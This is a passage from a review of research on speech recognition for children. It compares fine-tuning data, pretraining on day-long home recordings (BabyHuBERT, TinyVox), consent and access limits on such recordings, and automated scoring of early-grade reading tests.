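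Even the models trained on five minutes of speech produced somewhat useful transcripts. In *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children*, Louw, Sharratt and colleagues (2025) translated the transcripts into English and had a language model score the stories. The scores explained 52% of the variation in experts' marks for storytelling in each language. With perfect transcripts, they explained 67% for Afrikaans and 58% for isiXhosa.

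The same system was less convincing at deciding which children needed help. It was right for 64% of the isiXhosa children, close to the 70% that a speech therapist got right when reassessing ten of them. But the reported accuracy, recall and F1 fit only one set of counts, in which 24 of the 28 children belonged to one group and the system misjudged all four of the others. Assigning every child to the larger group would have been right 86% of the time.

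### Why the right stories helped more than the right voices

Half an hour of one adult reading children's stories lowered the word error rate by 13.7 points in Afrikaans and 10.2 in isiXhosa. These reductions were at least 1.5 times those from 56 hours of about 200 adults reading documents. Since the document recordings had more speech and more speakers, the most likely reason for the difference is the words being read.

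Children describing the same pictures use many of the same words. Louw and colleagues counted only 1,140 different words in the Afrikaans recordings. Once Whisper's decoder has been trained on many stories about a cat, a butterfly and a ball, it can transcribe an unclear sound as one of those words, including "butterfly", which rarely appears in government documents.

Jacobs and colleagues also converted the five minutes of child speech into other children's voices. This added new voices but no new words, and the WER didn't improve.

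Real recordings of children were still essential, at least for Afrikaans. A model fine-tuned only on the adult's stories and their converted copies had a WER of 53.9%, and adding the five minutes of child speech cut it to 31.6%. Voice conversion keeps the adult's timing and clear pronunciation, so the copies contain no false starts, immature speech sounds or preschool noise for the model to learn from. In isiXhosa the five minutes helped less, lowering the WER from 76.1% to 68.1%, perhaps because the model was still learning the language itself.

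Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, separated text from voice more cleanly. They used a speech synthesiser that copies a child's voice from a clip of about four seconds and can then read any sentence in that voice. One set of voices and sentences came from children aged 7 to 12 telling stories in English, and the other from MyST, the recordings of pupils talking to a science tutor. The researchers made about 16,000 clips for each combination, fine-tuned Whisper's small model on them, and tested it on real recordings of children telling stories:

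| | Sentences from stories | Sentences from science lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Voices of the storytellers | 16.4% | 24.5% |
| Voices of the science pupils | 17.7% | 26.5% |

The wrong sentences raised the WER by eight or nine points, and the wrong voices by only one or two. The WER was 19.8% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on the wrong sentences was worse than not fine-tuning. But both groups of voices belonged to children of similar ages, so the experiment can't show how much using adult voices would raise the WER.

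Cloned voices were also a poor substitute for real ones. Fine-tuning on 9.5 hours of real stories from 116 children gave a WER of 8.8%, and adding the cloned speech brought no further gain. Fine-tuning on 168 hours of real MyST recordings, nearly 18 times as much child speech, was far less useful, with a WER of 17.7%, because the children were talking about science.

### Four hours of Slovak television and radio

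Larger models with more text to draw on can do well with a few hours. Staš, Ondáš and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Database and Models for Children's Speech*, collected almost five hours of speech by 303 Slovak children aged 4 to 12, mostly from a television talk show. They discarded 36 of 70 radio episodes because of background noise, so their recordings are cleaner than most made in classrooms. They used just under four hours for fine-tuning and tested on 46 minutes from 29 children:

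| | MMS | Whisper medium |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1% | 44.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with altered copies of the recordings | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| The same, plus a language model | 15.1% | – |

The researchers made the altered copies by changing the speed of the speech and hiding parts of the signal. This lowered the WER by about one point. The language model removed a third of the errors that MMS still made, probably by correcting misspelled words. Without it, fine-tuned MMS made more errors than fine-tuned Whisper, presumably because Whisper's decoder already contained some knowledge of Slovak words.

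Staš and colleagues don't describe the text behind their language model. If it included transcripts from the same shows, the 15.1% is too optimistic. The recogniser they used for first drafts of the transcripts has a dictionary of 558,000 Slovak words, so they clearly had access to plenty of text. A team working on a rarely written language couldn't count on the same gain.

The researchers describe the test set as a random selection of clips from the talk show, but they probably kept all the clips from each child or episode together. The 389 test clips came from only 29 of the show's 103 children, whereas a random draw of that many clips would have included nearly all 103. Selecting clips individually could have put the same children in both the training and test data.

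### Repeated readings in Bambara

*Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara* (2026) comes closest to what a school in a low-resource language would need. Dembele, Diarra and colleagues built An be kalan, a reading app for Malian schools, and used it to record 60 children and teenagers, aged 9 to 18, reading from 22 Bambara textbooks. After cleaning, 47 hours of recordings remained. But each book was read 19 to 31 times, so a single reading of every text came to only 1.6 hours.

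This allowed the researchers to compare a small set without repeats against a set 30 times as large with the same words. They tried both on two models that had already learned Bambara from about 130 hours of speech. Soloni has 114 million parameters, and QuartzNet has 18 million. The test used 11 other children reading 11 other books:

| Child speech used for fine-tuning | Soloni WER | QuartzNet WER |
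|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | – |
| 1.6 hours, each text once | 23% | 93% |
| 47 hours, including repeated readings | 22% | 40% |

Nearly all of Soloni's improvement came from the first 1.6 hours. The other 45 hours improved it by one more point, too small a difference to rely on with 11 test children. Soloni's CER fell from 15% to 8% overall. Hiding random patches of the signal during training didn't help, and with the smaller set it raised Soloni's WER to 26%.

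QuartzNet did need the repeat recordings. It had already trained on Bambara, so its WER of 93% without them suggests that fine-tuning on so little speech damaged the model, and that the repeats mainly prevented this damage.

Dembele and colleagues conclude that they should collect more varied texts instead of more readings of the same ones. During training, the WER on the textbooks fell below 4%, but Soloni's WER on held-out material stayed at about 23%. The model had therefore almost memorised the 22 textbooks. Their conclusion is reasonable, but no experiment tested it by adding new texts.

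The cloned-voice study by Goodarzi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that more varied sentences help. They fixed the number of clips at 8,000 and varied how many different sentences the clips contained. The word error rate on stories was 16.6% with 967 sentences, each in about eight voices, and 17.6% with the full range of sentences, a difference within the margin of error.

The two results are compatible if a model mainly needs text of the right kind, and needs varied text only until its training data covers most of the words. Goodarzi and colleagues used Whisper, which had been trained on a huge amount of English, so a thousand sentences may have been enough to adapt it to children's stories. Soloni was trained on only 130 hours of Bambara speech, so a new textbook is much more likely to contain words missing from its training data.

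A reading test with fixed passages is a special case because developers know every word in advance and can train a model on the passages. But a model that has memorised them may write the expected word when a child misreads it, as Whisper did when Dietz Smith and colleagues gave it the text.

Fine-tuning roughly halved the WER, from 56% to 29% for children under ten and from 42% to 22% for all readers. If the clips were equally long, readers aged ten and over had a WER of about 21% after fine-tuning. The figures for the under-tens come from only 93 clips. Most of the training speech came from readers aged 13 to 17, so the under-tens' higher error rate could reflect a shortage of young voices in training as well as the difficulty of recognising them.

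Soloni transcribes eight seconds of speech in less than a second on a mid-priced phone, without an internet connection. Evaluators supported continued use of the app in nine of ten classroom trials, but all the children who took part were at least ten years old.

### Hundreds of hours of English

In the largest effort so far, the Pasketti project, DrivenData combined existing collections of English child speech, paid for new transcripts and ran a competition in early 2026. It then made its own model, pasketti-word, by fine-tuning Qwen3-ASR on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. Qwen3-ASR is a recogniser with 1.7 billion parameters that uses a language model as its decoder.

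The model's WER was 31% at ages three to four, 11% at five to seven, 10% at eight to eleven and 5% at twelve and over. DrivenData says the model makes roughly half as many errors as the best open alternatives.

Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, used part of the same data and reports what each age group contributed. Li left Nvidia's Parakeet model unchanged and trained a small adapter on 288 hours of child speech. No child appears in both training and test sets:

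| Age | Children in training | Hours in training | WER, unadapted | WER with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 200 | 27 | 58.2% | about 37% |
| 5–7 | 1,629 | 72 | 34.2% | 14.9% |
| 8–11 | 1,012 | 180 | 14.7% | about 8.5% |
| 12 and over | 148 | 6 | 41.1% | 4.8% |

The youngest group had over four times as many hours of speech as the oldest but a far higher error rate. Its WER also fell by the smallest proportion, about a third, compared with more than half for ages five to seven. So a shortage of speech from the youngest group doesn't fully explain its high error rate.

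The low error rate for the oldest group is weak evidence about teenagers' speech in general because, as Li points out, that group's recordings are all single words, made to test pronunciation. The unadapted model got 41% of them wrong, far more than for children aged eight to eleven, who mostly read longer passages. After fine-tuning, it got 5% wrong. This suggests that a model can learn to handle isolated words, which is encouraging for reading tests. But pronunciation tests often give every speaker the same words, so the model may have learned those particular words. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) warns that tests which reuse training sentences can show lower error rates than a system would achieve on new text.

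Differences in recording type also make the other groups harder to compare. Recordings from the two youngest groups mix single words and short utterances, which provide less context than the passages read by older children. The test set had only 13 children aged three to four.

Li trained an extra adapter for each age group, which lowered the overall WER only slightly, from 12.5% to 12.3%. The improvement was statistically significant but too small to matter in a classroom.

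Making the models bigger also did little. Doubling the size of Li's shared adapter brought no consistent gain. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Parakeet on MyST and got a word error rate of 8.95% with 0.6 billion parameters and 8.84% with 1.1 billion. They take this as a sign that the data is limiting performance. Computing costs are modest. Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best competition entries cost between $50 and $250 to train.

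A team that tests a model on its own data can greatly underestimate the model's error rate. *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, ZFTurbo's description of one competition entry, reports a word error rate of 10% on recordings set aside from the training data and 20% on the organisers' hidden test. The competition winner scored 19% on the same test.

It also matters to schools that the competition required transcripts of the words a child meant to say. A model trained this way should write "cup" when a child says "tup", and will tend to leave out hesitations and false starts.

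### More hours or more children?

The first few hours of child speech bring most of the gain. *Mind the Shift* (2026) describes fine-tuning WavLM and two similar models on subsets of MyST. Wizwand's page *Child Automatic Speech Recognition on MyST 1h* and its pages for *MyST 5h* and *MyST 10h* list WavLM's WER as 22.5% with one hour of speech, 13.3% with five and 12.0% with ten. WavLM had not produced text before fine-tuning, so part of the early gain came from learning to turn speech into text. *WorldSpeech* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper models on one language at a time and found the steepest gains in the first 200 hours and smaller ones after 500, but its recordings aren't specifically of children.

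A few well-chosen minutes from each child can replace several hours. Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Further Fine-tuning Wav2vec2.0 in Low Resource Settings*, started from a wav2vec 2.0 model that had learned Dutch from adults. They fine-tuned it on different selections from JASMIN, the quiet recordings of Dutch children. They tested it on JASMIN and on a separate set of stories that children had read aloud in classrooms:

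| Child speech used for fine-tuning | Hours | JASMIN, all test children | JASMIN, six new children | Classroom stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.2% | 13.9% | 39.5% |
| Reading by 65 children | 4.4 | 10.9% | 12.2% | 48.6% |
| Selected sentences from the same 65, with many mispronunciations | about 1 | 11.1% | 11.7% | 43.7% |
| All the reading, plus conversation by the same children | 8 | 11.4% | 12.1% | 44.5% |
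| All the reading, plus reading by non-native children | 8 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning on one hour of speech from 65 children worked about as well as fine-tuning on 4.4 hours from the same children. In the last two rows, adding speech from new children lowered the WER for the six unfamiliar test children by a point, while adding more from familiar children made almost no difference. That fits the idea that a model needs to train on many speakers to recognise a new child well. However, the six children read for only 14 minutes in total, so at 100 words a minute a one-point difference is about 14 words. The two kinds of added speech also differed in style, as one was conversation and the other was reading.

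Extra speakers seem to help most when the model is tested on a different kind of speech. Using 16,000 clips made from cloned voices, Goodarzi and colleagues got about the same WER on stories with 5 voices (17.4%) as with 80 (17.0%). On recordings of science lessons, WER fell from 22.6% with 5 voices to 20.8% with 40, and did not improve further with 80.

Testing a model on speakers from its training data can also overstate how well it recognises new speakers. *Mići Princ* (2026) fine-tuned a recogniser on an audiobook in Chakavian, a Croatian dialect. Fine-tuning removed 63% of the word errors for two speakers who appeared in the training data, but only 40% and 45% for two who didn't.

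A recogniser for a language with few recordings of children could learn from child speech in other languages. Rolland, Abad and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Transfer Learning for Children Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained one model on small collections of child speech from several languages and then adapted it to a new language. This worked better than training on the new language alone. The other languages could supply more examples of children's voices, but the model would still have to learn the words from the new language itself.

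These gains may not hold for recordings made in a different room. On the classroom stories, all of Gao and colleagues' fine-tuned models did worse than the model that had never trained on children's speech. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on a small, clean collection makes a model less able to handle other conditions. On recordings made at home, the fine-tuned models did better than the original, and the WER on stories fell from 53.2% to about 40%. The researchers had used a few minutes of home recordings to decide when to stop training, which may have helped. Lathouwers and colleagues fine-tuned a medium Whisper model on the same quiet collection, and its WER was 5.5% on that collection but 70% on noisy recordings.

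The Pasketti competition had far more data but a similar problem. An adapter lowered the WER of the winner's Parakeet model from 32.0% to 23.5% on the main test set, but only from 56.8% to 56.1% on noisy classroom recordings. Switching to Qwen3-ASR and averaging several fine-tuned versions lowered the classroom figure to 48.4%. Flasterstein and colleagues recommend collecting or transcribing more speech from younger children, under-represented dialects and noisy settings, where the models do worst.

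## Do models pretrained on recordings of children do better?

They do on the babble and first words of very young children. BabyHuBERT was pretrained on 13,000 hours of audio from recorders worn by young children. After fine-tuning, it got 46% of very young children's speech sounds wrong, compared with 52% for the best model pretrained on adults. But the models differ in many other ways, so the children's voices may not be the reason for the improvement. The studies also didn't test BabyHuBERT on transcribing words or scoring children's reading, so its value to a school is unknown.

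### Recording a child's whole day

Self-supervised pretraining needs only audio, so nobody has to transcribe the recordings. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of collecting this audio. A child wears a small recorder on the chest, often for 8 to 16 hours, while the family goes about its normal day. Most researchers use a device from the LENA Foundation that costs $200 to $400. Teams that record hundreds of families often use cheap USB recorders instead.

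A recorder's price is a poor guide to its quality. Peurey and colleagues report a laboratory test in which two USB devices that looked identical recorded the same audio. An open-source program that identifies who is speaking scored 68% on the recording from the $14 device and 45% on the one from the $21 device. LENA's own software scored 67% on a recording from LENA's device. Families also make mistakes, such as leaving the recorder on a table or in a drawer.

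Labelling takes far more work than recording. For *Towards Robust Family-Infant Audio Analysis Based on Unsupervised Pretraining of Wav2vec 2.0* (2023), Li, Hasegawa-Johnson and McElwain gathered 1,100 hours of recordings from 110 American families whose children wore a recorder for two or three days. People labelled only 10.6 hours of home recordings from that device, marking who was speaking and whether a baby was crying, fussing or babbling. This is much quicker than transcribing each sound.

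The audio is also noisy, which makes it hard to use. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) cites an estimated average SNR of 0 to 10 dB. In the earlier tablet example, speech from a child about 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the microphone would have the same range of SNRs.

### How BabyHuBERT learned

Charlot, Kunze and colleagues (2025), in *BabyHuBERT*, combined 19 collections with 39,029 hours of recordings in more than 40 languages. They prepared the audio and trained the model as follows:

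1. An older program found the stretches with speech. The researchers added surrounding audio to stretches shorter than two seconds and joined those less than two seconds apart, up to a limit of 30 seconds. This left 13,164 hours.
2. They ran some of this audio through WavLM, which had learned from adult speech, and sorted the resulting features into 500 clusters.
3. They trained a new model on these clusters by HuBERT's method.
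4. They sorted the new model's own features into 500 clusters and trained a second model on those. The second model is BabyHuBERT.

English makes up 57% of the 13,164 hours. The next largest sources are the Solomon Islands (1,855 hours, 12 languages) and Timor-Leste (1,838 hours, 28 languages). Yélî Dnye from Papua New Guinea, Tsimane from Bolivia and Tseltal from Mexico have roughly 200 to 600 hours each.

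The model may have learned from fewer than 13,000 hours of speech. Charlot and colleagues estimate that 80% of the original 39,029 hours of audio contained no speech, and that this fell to about 8% after the first step. But if only 20% of the original audio was speech, that is about 7,800 hours, and at least 40% of the remaining audio would have to contain no speech, so the two estimates can't both be right.

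The researchers tested BabyHuBERT on working out who is speaking and when, which any system has to do before it can transcribe one child in a busy room. They fine-tuned it on a 670-hour labelled collection and tested it on 20 hours from English-speaking families. The score is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The last row shows how well a second person's labels matched the first person's:

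| | Child wearing the recorder | Other children | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENA's software | 54.9% | 28.5% | 37.2% | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| System built on Whisper | 68.4% | 20.6% | 56.7% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| BabyHuBERT | 67.1% | 56.1% | 68.8% | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| Second person | 79.7% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 71.5% | 69.8% |

BabyHuBERT's average score is within three points of the second person's, but only because it did better than that person at identifying adults. At identifying the child wearing the recorder, it scored 12.6 points lower than the person and slightly lower than the system built on Whisper. Its largest advantage over the older systems was in identifying other children, which would be useful in a classroom.

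The 66.9% comes from the best of many training runs, and the researchers chose that run using separate validation data. The average over ten runs was 64.2%. With the same fine-tuning, ordinary HuBERT averaged 50.7%. An English model that Li and colleagues had pretrained on 4,300 hours of family recordings averaged 58.4%.

### Six models on the same children

Lavechin and colleagues built TinyVox to compare how well pretrained models transcribe speech sounds. The dataset comes from PhonBank, an archive of research on children's pronunciation, and has more than half a million transcribed vocalisations, totalling 388 hours, from 560 children aged five months to eight years. Half of the vocalisations come from children younger than about two and a half. English accounts for 52% of the vocalisations, French for 31%, Portuguese for 9%, German for 6% and Spanish for 2%.

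The researchers checked 200 clips at random and found that 58 contained other people's speech or toy sounds because someone had marked the start or end of the vocalisation inaccurately. The transcripts cover only the target child, so a model has to learn not to transcribe other speakers.

Lavechin and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models in the same way, with the same kind of CTC output, and trained each one five times. They kept every child in only one of the training, validation and test sets. These are the validation results for five of the models:

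| Model | Pretraining audio | Hours | Transformer layers | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | English audiobooks | 960 | 12 | 57.5% |
| WavLM | English audiobooks | 960 | 12 | 55.6% |
| Li and colleagues' model | American families at home | 4,300 | 12 | 54.8% |
| XLSR | Adults in 53 languages | 53,000 | 24 | 52.2% |
| BabyHuBERT | Families in more than 40 languages | 13,000 | 12 | 46.2% |

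HuBERT, the sixth model, did about as well as the other two that had learned from audiobooks. (Other papers put XLSR's pretraining at 56,000 hours.)

BabyHuBERT beat XLSR by six points with half as many layers and a quarter of the audio. Larger models and more data usually lower error rates, so something else must have made up for both disadvantages, and the obvious candidate is pretraining on recordings of children.

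The English family model's results make this less certain. Its pretraining data also included thousands of hours of recordings of young children, but its PER was less than a point below WavLM's and 2.6 points above XLSR's. If children's voices mattered most, it should have beaten XLSR. BabyHuBERT was pretrained on three times as many hours as the family model, in dozens more languages and with a different training method, and any of these differences could explain its lead. The family model may also be unusually hard to fine-tune. Lavechin and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to fine-tune it on a collection now part of TinyVox, in which training broke down.

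BabyHuBERT also depends partly on adult speech, because its first set of clusters came from a version of WavLM pretrained on 94,000 hours of English. Recordings of children contain a lot of adult speech too. In the labelled collection that Charlot and colleagues used for fine-tuning, adults speak for 274 hours and children for 169. A model pretrained on such audio adapts to household noise, distant voices and overlapping speech as well as to children's voices, and TinyVox contains all of these.

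### Attempts to narrow down the cause

Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment. They took two wav2vec 2.0 models of the same size, one pretrained on 960 hours of audiobooks and the other on their 1,100 hours of home recordings. Both learned only from English. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same labels and measured F1:

| Task | Audiobooks, 960 hours | Home, 1,100 hours | Home, 4,300 hours |
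|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | 62.8% | 68.2% | 71.5% |
| Crying, fussing or babbling | 54.9% | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| Type of adult vocalisation | 59.2% | 63.0% | 66.9% |
| Average | 59.0% | 65.8% | 69.1% |

Between models with nearly the same design, language and hours of pretraining audio, pretraining on home recordings improved results by about seven points. The gain was largest for the babies' own sounds, which suggests that including children's voices in pretraining helps. But the 1,100 hours of home recordings came from the same type of recorder as the test recordings, so the matching microphone may account for part of the gain. The test covered only four families and didn't involve transcription.

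A later study suggests that the recording setting matters even when the speaker is an adult. In *Context-aware child-directed speech detection from long-form recordings*, Charlot, Kunze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a similar set of six models to classify whether an adult was talking to the child or to someone else. BabyHuBERT had an average F1 of 53.2%, and the other five scored between 41.5% and 47.3%. Since the models were classifying adult speech, better recognition of children's voices can't fully explain BabyHuBERT's higher score. Exposure during pretraining to the sound of homes, or to the way adults talk to small children, may have helped. The English family model again did no better than the best models pretrained on adults.

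To isolate the effect of children's voices, researchers would need to pretrain two models on equal hours of the same home recordings, with the children's voices removed from one set. Overlapping speech would make those voices hard to remove cleanly.

The advantage also seems to shrink with more developed speech. Feng and colleagues compared BabyHuBERT with Whisper's large model on several classification tasks, scored by macro-F1:

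| Task | BabyHuBERT | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|
| Type of early vocalisation, BabbleCor | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Type of early vocalisation, SpeechMaturity | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| Correct or incorrect American "r" | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Intelligible or not, autistic children who speak little | 61.4% | 66.1% |
| Pronunciation accuracy, non-native children and adults | 59.8% | 64.9% |

BabyHuBERT did better than Whisper on babble but worse on intelligibility and pronunciation accuracy. The comparison puts BabyHuBERT at a disadvantage, though, because Feng and colleagues adapted Whisper with LoRA but left BabyHuBERT's own weights unchanged. They didn't test BabyHuBERT on word transcription.

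With enough transcribed child speech, general-purpose models also do well on speech sounds. The Pasketti competition had a second track for transcribing exactly how children pronounced words. Flasterstein and colleagues report that the winners combined WavLM with models such as HuBERT, Whisper and Parakeet, none of them pretrained on day-long recordings of children. The organisers retrained the winning approach on more data. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* compares the result with PhoneticXeus, a general recogniser of speech sounds:

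| Age | PER, retrained model | PER, PhoneticXeus |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 36% | 66% |
| 5–7 | 32% | 52% |
| 8–11 | 21% | 44% |
| 12 and over | 16% | 42% |

These figures aren't comparable with those for TinyVox, which has younger children and different recordings. BabyHuBERT's absence also doesn't mean that it would have done worse. It exists only in a small size, and its licence forbids commercial use, which would have been awkward in a competition that released its winners under open-source licences.

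### Twenty seconds of surrounding audio

BabAR, the finished recogniser, is BabyHuBERT fine-tuned on TinyVox. Lavechin and colleagues improved it further by giving the model equal amounts of audio from before and after each vocalisation. The encoder processed the whole window, but they used only the frames of the vocalisation itself for training and output.

With 20 seconds of extra audio, validation PER fell from 46.2% to 43.5%. The first ten seconds accounted for two percentage points of the drop and the next ten for 0.7. Going up to 25 or 30 seconds didn't help further.

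Lavechin and colleagues suggest three explanations. The extra audio may help the model tell the target child from other speakers, let it adjust to the child's voice, or contain clues to the words, as when a parent says "say daddy". A fourth possibility is that longer input helps simply because BabyHuBERT was pretrained on pieces of at least two seconds, and a half-second clip on its own is shorter than any of them.

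The experiment can't separate these explanations. Replacing the surrounding audio with another child's speech, or with the same child's speech from a different day, would show how much the voice matters, and removing only the adults' speech would show how much their prompts matter.

In a reading test, a model that uses what adults say could transcribe the right word instead of the child's mistake if a teacher corrects the child a few seconds later. A model that only adjusts to the child's voice wouldn't have this problem.

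Extra audio helped far more in the 2026 study of whom adults were addressing. Average F1 rose from 53.2% with no context to 67.0% with a ten-second window, then fell to 63.7% with a 30-second window. Identifying the addressee depends heavily on who spoke just before and after, whereas most of the evidence for a speech sound is in the sound itself.

### Is a 42% error rate good?

On the test set, BabAR had a PER of 42.1%. Lavechin and colleagues compared it with two recognisers that had learned speech sounds from adults in many languages:

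| | BabAR | ZIPA | W2V2Phoneme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 4.9% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| Deletions | 15.8% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Substitutions | 21.4% | 46.2% | 51.8% |
| Total (PER) | 42.1% | 124.3% | 129.9% |

Much of the 80-point gap comes from insertions, because the adult-trained systems also transcribed parents and siblings audible in the clips. Without insertions, ZIPA's error rate would still be 64%, compared with 37% for BabAR.

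The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining, because neither of the other systems had trained on TinyVox. XLSR was also pretrained only on adult speech, and it reached 52.2% on the validation set after fine-tuning on the same transcripts. Most of the gap therefore comes from fine-tuning on hundreds of hours of transcribed child speech.

Human transcribers also disagree about what young children say. Lavechin and colleagues cite studies in which transcribers agreed on between 51% and 97% of what they heard. Agreement was lower for vowels than for consonants, and lower for running speech than for single words. If two transcribers agree on 80% of the sounds, a recogniser that matched one of them perfectly would still have a PER of about 20% against the other. Some of BabAR's 42.1% PER must come from this kind of disagreement, but nobody has measured how much, because TinyVox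 has no second set of transcripts. The comparison with human transcribers doesn't show that BabAR is as accurate as a person.

Many of the model's substitutions were sounds similar to the correct one. When it substituted another sound for "t", that sound was "d" 28% of the time and "k" 18% of the time. All three are stop consonants, and 63% of the substitutions for stops were other stops.

Such errors may not matter much for studying how speech develops. Lavechin and colleagues ran BabAR on day-long recordings of 44 American babies and measured how often their vocalisations combined a consonant with a vowel. The average rose from 6 to 17 months, in line with the results of 43 earlier studies that relied on human listeners. Individual errors have little effect on an average over hundreds of vocalisations per child, but they would matter in a reading test, where a child who reads "tip" as "dip"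 has made a mistake.

### Older children and other languages

Children learning to read are at or above the upper end of TinyVox's age range, and the day-long recordings also come mainly from younger children. So these results don't show that BabyHuBERT would help with a nine-year-old reading a word list.

All five languages in TinyVox are European. BabAR's test PER was 32.7% for English, 52.4% for French, and between 26% and 38% for the other three, which had only about half an hour of test speech each. The small amount of French in BabyHuBERT's pretraining (37 hours) probably doesn't explain the high French PER, because Portuguese isn't among the languages listed for the pretraining recordings and its PER was 32.9%. Lavechin and colleagues warn that the children's ages, their activities and the quality of the transcripts also differ between languages.

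The evidence from less-studied languages is better for the task of identifying speakers. BabyHuBERT's F1 was 14.0 points higher than HuBERT's on recordings from Vanuatu, which weren't in BabyHuBERT's pretraining data, and 18.3 points higher on recordings from the Solomon Islands, which supplied 14% of that data. These gains may not carry over to transcription, because a model can tell a child from a woman without knowing any words in their language. None of the 19 pretraining collections comes from Africa, where many of the low-resource languages in recogniser benchmarks are spoken.

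### Who may use the recordings

A recorder that runs all day picks up arguments, visitors and neighbours as well as the child. Sheth, Borst and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Benchmarking Datasets from Long-Form Recordings*, point out that some of the people recorded may never have agreed to take part. Of the 27 labelled collections they gathered, 21 have restricted access. Li and colleagues promised families not to share the recordings outside the research team. Many families said they took part only because computers would process nearly all the audio without anyone listening.

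These restrictions reduce accuracy. When Sheth and colleagues used only public collections to retrain a BabyHuBERT system that identifies speakers, its average F1 was 44.4%. Retraining with the restricted recordings gave 62.2%, compared with 65.1% for the existing system.

They attribute the poor result to the public data being small and narrow, but size can't be the problem, because by their own count the public collections have about 2,800 hours of labelled audio and the restricted ones about 300. The public audio is nearly all in English or Minnan, a Chinese language spoken in Taiwan, while the restricted audio is day-long recordings in at least 18 languages. Variety and recording conditions seem to matter more here than the number of hours.

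Sheth and colleagues propose giving researchers only as much access as their work requires. Approved developers could train models on the raw audio, while other researchers would see only results, such as how many times a child spoke. The trained models also need rules, because they can memorise parts of their training data. Anyone can apply for *CHILDES-Aligned*, a set of English child speech, but each request is reviewed manually, and users may not pass on the audio or use it commercially.

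Charlot and colleagues released BabyHuBERT after an independent ethics assessment that considered consent, privacy and the rights of indigenous communities over their data. The licence forbids surveillance and commercial use, and it applies the same terms to any model built from BabyHuBERT. A university could therefore evaluate the model on children's reading, but a company couldn't sell a reading test based on it.

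## Can a reading test be scored when the transcript is unreliable?

A reading test can still be scored if it has a small, fixed set of letters and words and the program only has to decide whether the child read each one correctly. In a South African study of ten isiXhosa letters and words, the best model agreed with human markers on 92% of recordings, which would still leave about eight wrong marks in every 100. An unadapted recogniser correctly transcribed only about one in eight correct readings. The study tested only recordings on which three people had agreed.

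### What the Early Grade Reading Assessment asks for

The Early Grade Reading Assessment (EGRA) has reached over 75 low- and middle-income countries and 125 languages, according to *Learning to read in a local language in Uganda*. An assessor marks the answers as the child reads. USAID's *Toolkit for the Early-Grade Reading Assessment Adapted for Zambia*, from the US government's aid agency, describes four reading tasks, all timed:

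- 100 letter sounds, in ten rows of ten
- 100 syllables
- 50 made-up words that follow the spelling rules of the language
- a passage of up to 60 words, followed by questions about it

For the letters, syllables and made-up words, the score is

$$\text{Correct per minute} = \frac{\text{items attempted} - \text{items wrong}}{\text{seconds used}/60}$$

A child who attempts 50 letter sounds in a minute and gets 20 wrong scores 30. A child who finishes all 100 in 48 seconds with 10 wrong scores 112.5.

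The whole test takes about 30 minutes per child, which makes frequent testing expensive. Assessors must match the correct marks at least 90% of the time in their final training exercise. They accept regional accents because the test measures whether children know the letters, not how they pronounce them.

*The early grade reading assessment (EGRA)* (2015) explains that the test is meant to inform education systems and programmes. A few wrong marks matter little for that purpose if the average is right, but a teacher who wants to know which letters a child still has to learn needs the individual marks to be right.

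### Checking for one expected answer

A recogniser that transcribes speech has to choose among all the words it can write. A scoring program is given the word the child is looking at, such as "inja" (dog), so it only has to decide whether the child read that word. If the child said something else, the program doesn't need to identify it.

*ASR In Literacy* (Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues, 2026) calls the second job identification, to distinguish it from transcription. When a child misreads "sat" as "sit", a recogniser that is transcribing may still write "sat", and the teacher never learns of the mistake.

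Knowing what a child was supposed to read doesn't make it easy to decide whether they read it correctly. In noisy Dutch recordings, accepting only transcripts that matched the prompt rejected two thirds of the correct readings. Comparing Afrikaans children's speech with an adult's recordings accepted most of the wrong words. A third option is to train a model on many children's correct and incorrect attempts at the same item.

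### Ten isiXhosa letters and words

Chevtchenko and colleagues took this third approach with pupils in grades one to four. The pupils saw items one at a time on a screen, read each aloud and pressed a button to move on. The items were the letters and letter combinations "d", "n", "v", "hl" and "ng", and the words "ewe" (yes), "hayi" (no), "inja" (dog), "kude" (far) and "molo" (hello). In eight months the researchers collected 14,971 recordings, totalling about 19 hours. The recordings last about four seconds on average, and many contain classroom noise or several attempts at the item.

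Three fluent isiXhosa speakers marked every recording as correct or incorrect. All three agreed on 12,747 recordings (85%), and the researchers used only those. They fine-tuned three models with different numbers of correct and incorrect examples, either separately for each item or on several items together. Each test used 50 correct and 50 incorrect readings of each item, and they repeated it with five random selections.

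The best accuracies were 92.2% for Whisper, 91.7% for wav2vec 2.0 and 87.0% for mHuBERT-147. Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 92% is a weaker result than a WER of 8% would be. Whisper did best with a separate model for each item, trained on 300 correct and 300 incorrect readings. Wav2vec 2.0 did best when one model learned three items together, perhaps because it could learn about children's voices and classroom noise from the recordings of all three.

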